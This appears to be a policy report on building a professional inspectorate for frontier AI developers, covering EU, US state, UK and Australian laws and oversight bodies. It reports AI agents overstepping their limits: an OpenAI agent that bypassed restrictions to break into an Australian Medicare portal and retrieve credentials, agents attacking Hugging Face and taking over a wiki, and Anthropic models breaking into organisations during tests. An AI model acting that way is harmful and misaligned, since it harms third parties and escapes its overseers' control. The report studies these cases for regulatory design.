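# Designing a professional inspectorate for frontier AI developers

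## What an inspectorate is and what it must check at an AI developer

An inspectorate is a standing body of trained public officials with legal powers to check whether firms obey the rules. Nuclear power, banking and aviation have had such bodies for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, faced few binding rules until recently, so there was little to inspect. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that impose duties on them. The laws' success depends on whether officials can find out what happens inside the companies, and most of the evidence is on the companies' own computers.

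### Inspection, supervision, audit and evaluation

These four words overlap in ordinary use but name different activities. Suppose a developer claims to have tested a new model for dangerous cyber skills, such as breaking into computers, before its staff began using the model.

Inspection means using legal powers to check whether a company did what a rule required. An inspector would ask for the test records, find out from the access logs when staff first used the model, and compare that date with the dates of the tests.

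Supervision is broader and continues between visits. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over when and how to act on it. The approach comes from banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments and interview employees at all levels. A supervisor would not have to wait for the developer's claim, because she would know from regular reports that the model was in training. She might sit in on the meeting that discussed the test results, and could press for a delay if the results looked inadequate, even if no rule set a pass mark. Wills concedes that discretion can become arbitrary and that firms may not know in advance how to comply.

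An audit compares a company's conduct with a stated standard and ends in a written opinion. For an AI developer, the standard might be its own published safety policy, and the auditor would sample records to see whether the developer followed it. If the policy required only a weak test, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

Evaluation is a technical test of the model itself. An evaluator would give the model a set of hacking tasks and measure how many it completed. The result is direct evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but it cannot verify the claim about whether the company ran its own tests before or after staff got access.

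A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it may have run serious tests on time but on an earlier version of the model than the one its staff later used, which an inspector who compared only dates would miss.

### Information asymmetry and capture

A firm usually knows much more than its regulator, a situation economists call information asymmetry. At a frontier developer, part of the gap concerns facts: which models exist, what they did in testing, and who inside the company uses them. Wills points out that a developer may know of a jump in capability well before anyone outside does. The rest of the gap is a matter of skill, because an official with the complete test log still has to judge whether the tasks were hard enough and whether the testers did enough to bring out the model's abilities. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach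 as trusting the companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. The quality of that verification depends on the officials who do it.

A regulator that depends on firms for its knowledge is also at risk of regulatory capture, a drift towards serving the firms' interests instead of the public's. Capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, officials or their agency stand to gain something, such as a future job, a secure budget or less conflict with a powerful industry. An inspector who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to overlook a missing test record.

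Cultural capture needs no such reward. It happens when officials come to see the problem as the industry does. James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), traced it to identity, status and relationships. Regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as like themselves, look up to, or know socially. An inspector influenced in this way accepts that a developer's cyber test was adequate because engineers she admires told her so. Wills treats excessive deference as a weak form of capture and thinks the danger is greatest where firms pay far more than the state. Remedies for material capture work less well against cultural capture. A ban on moving to the industry removes a motive, but it has no effect on an official who doesn't want to move and has stopped doubting what the industry tells her.

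### The duties that need checking

In the European Union, the AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps in which the industry counts computing power. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour);
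- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out in more detail how a company can show that it complies. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to write a risk framework and to send the AI Office a report on each such model before they put it on the market.

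California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The bill also adds protection for employees who report safety violations, according to the analysis. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) adds that developers must update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state.

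New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern but has no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks from a developer's internal use of its models among the things the framework must also cover. From January 2027, companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the software vendor Carahsoft. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions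 of what the company has published. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that the processes work.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Illinois auditor must examine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's internal controls and its compliance with the Act's obligations in general. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way. The narrower reading seems better supported. Under it, a late or missing incident report could fall outside the audit, leaving only a public official in a position to find it.

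SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer and sets no level of cyber capability at which a company must withhold a model from its own staff. Skadden finds that the Illinois law generally tracks those of California and New York. An inspector under these laws would therefore spend much of her time checking whether a company has kept its own promises. Judging whether those promises are good enough is harder. The California Legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend on developers taking due care as well as on transparency.

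### What evidence would prove compliance

The table sorts the main duties by the evidence that an inspector would need. "Layman" means a competent official without technical training in AI.

| Duty | Where it applies | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the authorities of a model above the computing threshold | EU | Compute logs; records of chips used and training time | Specialist |
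| Publish a safety framework and update it yearly | California, New York, Illinois | Published documents, with dated versions | Layman |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | California, New York, Illinois | Published documents for the timing; internal records for accuracy | Layman for the timing, specialist for accuracy |
| Follow the framework in practice | EU Code, California, New York, Illinois | Internal records; interviews | Layman with specialist help |
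| Test for dangerous capabilities and assess the risk | EU; elsewhere as the framework promises | Internal test records; new tests on the model; compute logs | Specialist |
| Assess risks from internal use | California, Illinois | Access logs; internal records; interviews | Specialist |
| Report serious incidents on time | All four | Internal records and monitoring logs, set against the date of the report | Layman for the dates, specialist for unreported incidents |
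| Protect the model against theft and tampering | EU; elsewhere as the framework promises | Security checks, including attempted break-ins | Security specialist |
| Maintain channels for whistleblowers | California, Illinois | Internal records; interviews | Layman |
| Commission an independent annual audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Published report; the auditor's working papers | Layman for publication, specialist for quality |

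A layman can do a fair amount of this work. She can check whether a framework is on the company's website and whether it has changed in the past year, and she can count the days between an internal incident ticket and the report to the state. In interviews, anyone can ask an engineer whether colleagues used the model before the cyber tests were complete, but it takes some knowledge of how these companies work to pick the right engineer and notice an evasive answer.

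Compute logs record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. It takes a specialist to interpret them. A specialist can use them to estimate how much computing went into a model, see when training ended, and check whether a test that the company claims to have run left any trace on its machines.

Internal records matter most once something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) In a multistate letter to OpenAI the following month, the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) listed the records relevant to the attack, including all materials on the unreleased model, the company's internal reviews, and any earlier case of unauthorised access by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's logs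 contained at least one earlier case at the time.

### The Medicare portal and the limits of self-reporting

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not get some of the data, it bypassed the restrictions.

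The breach happened on 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in eastern Australia). OpenAI learned of it in August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the company's security team was documenting the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

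The report came late for two reasons. First, OpenAI did not know for almost eight weeks what its agent had done, although the evidence was in its logs. It found out only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to review old runs. Second, it then waited another month to report. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the response "not good enough".

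The content of the report was unreliable too. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). On 18 September, officials wrote in a briefing for the responsible minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials, while the agency's security team was still checking OpenAI's report against the agency's logs. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement of 28 September included credentials among the things the model retrieved.

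This was not an isolated lapse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident only after Reuters had broken the story. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

The Medicare case is arguably also a point in favour of self-reporting. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and an inspectorate would probably have struggled to find it unaided. The company's review covered billions of runs. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search for similar incidents. No public body is likely to match that, so the first search will have to remain the company's job. Inspectors can check that the company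 searches at all, reports what it finds within days, and gives an account that matches the logs.

Existing American laws might not have helped much. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its other categories concern stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer. An agent that copies files from a government server would probably not qualify. Australia's review of the affair recommended considering a time-bound duty to report cyber incidents that agents cause and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In November the government announced plans for such a duty and a regulator to enforce it, but Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government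 has not yet defined an incident or specified what "rapidly" means.

### Why a developer is harder to inspect than a reactor or a bank

Nuclear inspectors can compare pressure, temperature and radiation dose with limits that engineers broadly agree on. Bank supervisors have capital ratios, which can be manipulated but give both sides a common number to argue about. There are few agreed measures of safety for AI models. One expert, whose comment on an agent intrusion was published by the science news service Scimex, argued that no single output or benchmark score can capture such an event, because the danger built up over a sequence of actions. The same system may also behave very differently with different tools, access, time or safeguards, so a developer's statement that it "tested for cyber skills" means little until an inspector knows which of these the model had during the test.

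An AI developer can also change what inspectors have examined within days by retraining a model, loosening a safeguard or connecting a new tool. Last month's test results may then no longer apply. A nuclear reactor changes little in the months after an inspection, and its operator will have documented any modification. Bank balance sheets also change quickly, so the difference from banking is one of degree. Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, so someone must decide which modifications are substantial. In practice the developer will decide first, and an annual auditor may arrive several versions later.

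Finally, much of the risk arises before there is a product. With most consumer goods, a regulator can wait until the maker wants to sell. A frontier model can do damage during training or testing, as the Medicare breach showed, and a company's staff may rely on it for months before the public hears of it. Wills lists the ability to detect such non-public deployments among the main advantages of supervision. The California and Illinois laws cover internal use through the risk assessments they require of developers. But they require transparency reports only when a developer deploys a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that entered the Medicare portal.

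## The bodies that now oversee frontier developers

Five public bodies have a specific role in overseeing frontier developers: the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and state offices in California and New York. The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. AISI and CAISI test models that companies choose to share with them. California's office mainly receives reports, and the law behind New York's office doesn't take effect until January 2027.

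### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 within its department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. The Office is therefore not an independent agency, and it answers through the department to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Two of its six units do most of the enforcement work on AI models. AI Safety (A3) deals with the most capable models, and Regulation and Compliance handles the wider legal duties.

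Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that evaluators can access source code. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

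The Office's approach resembles bank supervision more than inspection. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice. In these talks, which began in 2025, officials discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces risk. The Office will use its formal powers where talks are not enough, and it told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

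The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, though reports differ on the exact number. Politico counted 37 officials when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. A few days earlier, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36. In a parliamentary reply before August, Virkkunen said the whole Office had more than 140 staff and the safety unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Departures or a different way of counting could explain the difference between "over 40" and 37. The European Commission's web page gives a lower total for the Office, more than 125, but that figure is probably old, since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are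 plaguing the EU AI Office* already used it in 2025.

The safety and compliance units together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). In the summer of 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts in the two units over the course of 2027, if the budget allows. That would increase their staff by more than half, but some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of technical specialists will grow by less. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. The Commission's advertisement makes it doubtful that these were new staff who had already started work.

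The safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, stood in. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported Delescluse's appointment in December 2025, while Politico, as relayed by the Croatian news site tportal, dates it to January 2026. According to tportal, Delescluse is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety. He can draw on outside scientists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions an advisory panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

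The Office's total budget is hard to estimate, partly because the Office belongs to a larger department. Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported a plan to hire about 100 people with money moved within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Member states questioned the plan. In 2025 the Office offered €9 million from the same programme for outside technical help with monitoring systemic risks, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

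Technical staff also need access to the models they test. The Next Web reported that in the months before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking skills. The Office can now compel access. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it.

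### The Commission's information requests

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A spokesman said the requests covered copyright and the safety and security of models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

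Most of the requests were not about safety. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, while about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, as TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In October she told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients.

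The Commission's safety questions covered what safeguards the companies had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored the models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. A company can answer such questions by describing its own procedures. To check the description, officials would have to request the underlying records or test the model themselves.

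A second round of questions covered the summer's attack on Hugging Face and break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations during tests. On 9 November Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday. (Unnamed sources quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* date the questions about the incidents to October.) The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and whether they had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

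Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which was also true of OpenAI in the weeks after the Medicare breach.

Reporting did work in some cases. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents before making them public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained about the Hugging Face attack, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell members of parliament what it knew.

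It is also uncertain how far the AI Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, but not during testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although the Act has exemptions for research. A company could challenge either argument in court.

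Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Punto Informatico had already called the requests an investigation, but they are a preliminary step that need not lead to one.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

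### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI tests the most capable models, often before release. According to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint, it has more than 100 technical staff from universities, AI safety organisations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The columnist puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and says AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. The larger sum is more than three times the annual budget, so it probably covers several years.

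The government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the same amount. Neither source gives the period the funding covers. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has reportedly abolished. AFP quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, without naming his department, so its report does not show which department AISI now belongs to.

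AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Companies cooperate anyway, and AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI found several of the vulnerabilities listed in the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and a related model, Fable. Companies therefore make some use of AISI's work, although they decide which findings to publish. AISI also has influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

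The October budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Investigating an incident is closer to an inspector's job than testing a model is. But unless the unit has a legal right to a company's logs, it will depend on the company's cooperation, as AISI does.

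### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The column in Mint gives $10 million, apparently excluding the loan. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The staff comparison suggests CAISI employs dozens of people rather than hundreds. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

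CAISI's access to company models is voluntary. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see how the model could be misused. Experts from other parts of government can take part through a taskforce that CAISI convenes.

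Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of these evaluations. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the company documents that credited AISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies kept confidential, particularly where national security was at stake. But neither companies nor other government departments have to act on what it finds. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable in 2026.

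### The state offices in California and New York

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, now also receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires, along with summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports every year. SB 53 does not give the office the power to enter a company or demand its logs. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

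New York's RAISE Act places a new office for overseeing frontier developers in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Its staff will have colleagues who know how to examine a company, although their experience is with balance sheets rather than AI models.

It is unclear how many people either state has assigned to this work. State attorneys general requested OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack.

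### Comparing powers and expertise

The dates in the table show when each fact was reported or took effect.

| Body | Legal powers | Staff | Budget | Reports to | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and model access, order changes, impose fines and restrict models (August 2026) | Over 140 in total, most of the safety unit technical (before August 2026); 37 in the safety unit (August 2026) | Total unknown; €9 million tender for technical help (2025) | The Commission, through its digital department (2024) | Requests to more than 30 companies (August 2026); further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (November 2026) |
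| UK AISI | None; access is voluntary (September 2026) | Over 100 technical; total unknown (September 2026) | About £66 million a year (September 2026); £120 million extra, period unknown (October 2026) | UK government; department unclear (October 2026) | Tests of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 (2026) |
| US CAISI | None; access is voluntary (2026) | Less than a third of AISI's; technical share unknown (2026) | About $15 million (2026) | Department of Commerce, through its standards institute (2026) | More than 40 evaluations (2026) |
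| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general enforces (January 2026) | Unknown for AI (2026) | Unknown for AI (2026) | The governor (2026) | First public summary due in 2027 |
| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | Oversight under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Unknown (2026) | Unknown (2026) | Department of Financial Services (2026) | None under the Act, which is not yet in force (2026) |

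In Europe, the AI Office has powers that AISI lacks, but it appears to have far fewer specialists. If most of the roughly 40 people in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, the unit has between 20 and 40 specialists, compared with more than 100 at AISI. The gap could shrink if the Commission fills its new posts in 2027, or grow if AISI spends much of its extra money on staff.

AISI and the AI Office have clearly different powers in law, but the difference has so far mattered less in practice. AISI got early access to Mythos without any power to demand it, while the AI Office, which could not yet compel access either, had trouble getting it. Since August, the Office's only publicly known use of its new powers has been to send written questions. Demanding access to a model that a company does not want to share would test those powers better.

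The two bodies' specialists also do different work. AISI employs evaluators, who may never have checked whether a company reported an incident on time or followed its own safety policy. The AI Office is advertising for people who can test models and for staff who can audit companies and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. If the UK gave AISI legal powers, AISI would still need to hire auditors and investigators.

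Even the AI Office has few staff for the number of companies it oversees. It sent its safety questions to about 10 developers, and it has fewer than four safety officials per developer. These officials also have to develop evaluation methods, follow technical developments and handle incident reports.

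## Choosing the legal form and limiting political control

A new inspectorate's legal form determines who appoints its head, who can dismiss them, who approves the budget and who decides what the inspectorate publishes. A government can choose a different form from those of the EU AI Office and AISI.

These arrangements affect both the risk of capture by the industry and the separate risk of political control, in which a minister or president uses authority over an inspectorate's staff, money or publications to change how it treats a particular company or finding. A rule that reduces one risk can increase the other. For example, a minister who can dismiss the inspectorate's head at any time can remove one who has grown too close to the firms, but can also remove one who has annoyed a firm the minister wants to please.

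Some political control is legitimate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that government, accountable to parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. An inspectorate then applies those limits to individual companies, and this work needs the most protection from politicians.

### How nuclear safety was separated from nuclear promotion

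From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Costly safety requirements made promotion harder, and by the early 1970s critics in and outside Congress were accusing the commission of leniency on reactor safety and radiation. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it. Research and promotion went to a new energy administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

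Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, a commission set up by Japan's parliament to investigate it called the accident man-made and found that the regulators had come to serve the operators' interests. In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Ministry of the Environment. Parliament must approve its five members, who serve five-year terms. The law also restricts its officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

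Separation removes a conflict between duties, but staff can bring old attitudes with them. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, more than four years after the split. The United States nevertheless made a similar change to its offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

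Several AI bodies now combine oversight with promoting industry. CAISI is in the Department of Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State for that reason. Some units of the EU AI Office enforce the AI Act while others support European AI research and industry. In Britain, a regulator inside the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade would have the same problem.

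### Four legal forms

A unit inside a ministry is the quickest legal form to set up. It can use the ministry's lawyers and payroll, may need no new law, and has a politician who answers for its mistakes. The AI Office and CAISI are both units of this kind. But the politician also controls the unit's staff and money. A commissioner who wanted a trade deal with Washington could press the AI Office to be lenient with an American developer, and the head of the Office would have no independent legal position from which to refuse.

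An arm's-length agency has its own founding law and usually a head or board with fixed terms, as the NRC and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority do. It can build expertise over decades and make unpopular decisions. It is also slow to create. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls a new independent agency the cleanest slate but the hardest option to get through Congress, and thinks creating one could take years. Once the agency exists, ministers can blame it for decisions voters dislike, so the law has to say who holds it to account.

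Another option is for a technical institute to test models and give advice while a separate regulator holds the legal powers. Companies may be more open with scientists who cannot fine them, but the regulator then depends on the institute for much of its evidence.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's control. Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas notes that Congress has also used SROs for futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing. An SRO can pay more than the civil service and write rules faster, but the firms it regulates help run it.

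### British and Australian plans for a separate enforcer

The case for keeping AISI out of enforcement predates the current British debate. The Tony Blair Institute's (TBI) *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written after talks with people from industry, universities and civil society, proposed making AISI independent by law but giving it no regulatory powers. AISI's influence comes from its technical reputation and its working relationship with developers, and TBI thought regulatory powers would undermine both. It cited as a precedent the National Data Guardian, an independent official who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. It also warned against delaying independence. The government had planned to make its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and TBI thought this made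 the Centre less effective.

AISI's early access to Mythos partly supports this argument, but a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. The institute also wanted AISI to share information with existing regulators, partly so that those regulators could hold developers to account. A developer that expects AISI to pass on its findings has less reason to be open, even though AISI itself has no powers. The law would have to specify which findings go to the regulator and for what purpose.

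The Tony Blair Institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) went further and proposed one that would oversee the most advanced development under flexible, principles-based rules.

The Commons committee took a similar position in its report of 18 November 2026. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor the disclosure of incidents. It also guarantees no action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the remedy that the committee recommends: a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator distinct from AISI. The regulator could:

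- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit the release of a model;
- suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control.

Ministers would set the limits on acceptable risk, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. This division is sensible because it leaves value judgements to elected politicians and measurement to scientists, but it needs a rule for cases where the two overlap. For example, if AISI reports that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, someone must decide whether that exceeds the ministers' limit.

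British powers would also have limited reach. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A power to pause training would therefore directly affect few developers, but a power to suspend services in Britain would affect many more. The new regulator would also join many existing ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them.

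The government has so far relied on cooperation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wants an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

Australia's government is further along, having announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate. According to Piper Alderman, a new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. All frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluations. Each duty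 matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister in October. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for deciding which companies are covered. Piper Alderman also notes that it is unclear what an independent evaluation must involve and whether penalties will apply to directors personally.

### The American proposals for an SRO

Thomas first proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI company DeepMind, published an essay in favour of an industry-funded standards body and said he wanted it operating by the end of the year. Developers would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, so the body could test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Participation would be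 voluntary at first and later become a condition for releasing a model in the United States. The body would regulate Google, so Google has an interest in its design.

The government had a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, described an independent regulator that would check the safety of models with input from industry and report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. These plans left most of the institutional details open, and Thomas tried to fill them in.

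#### The board

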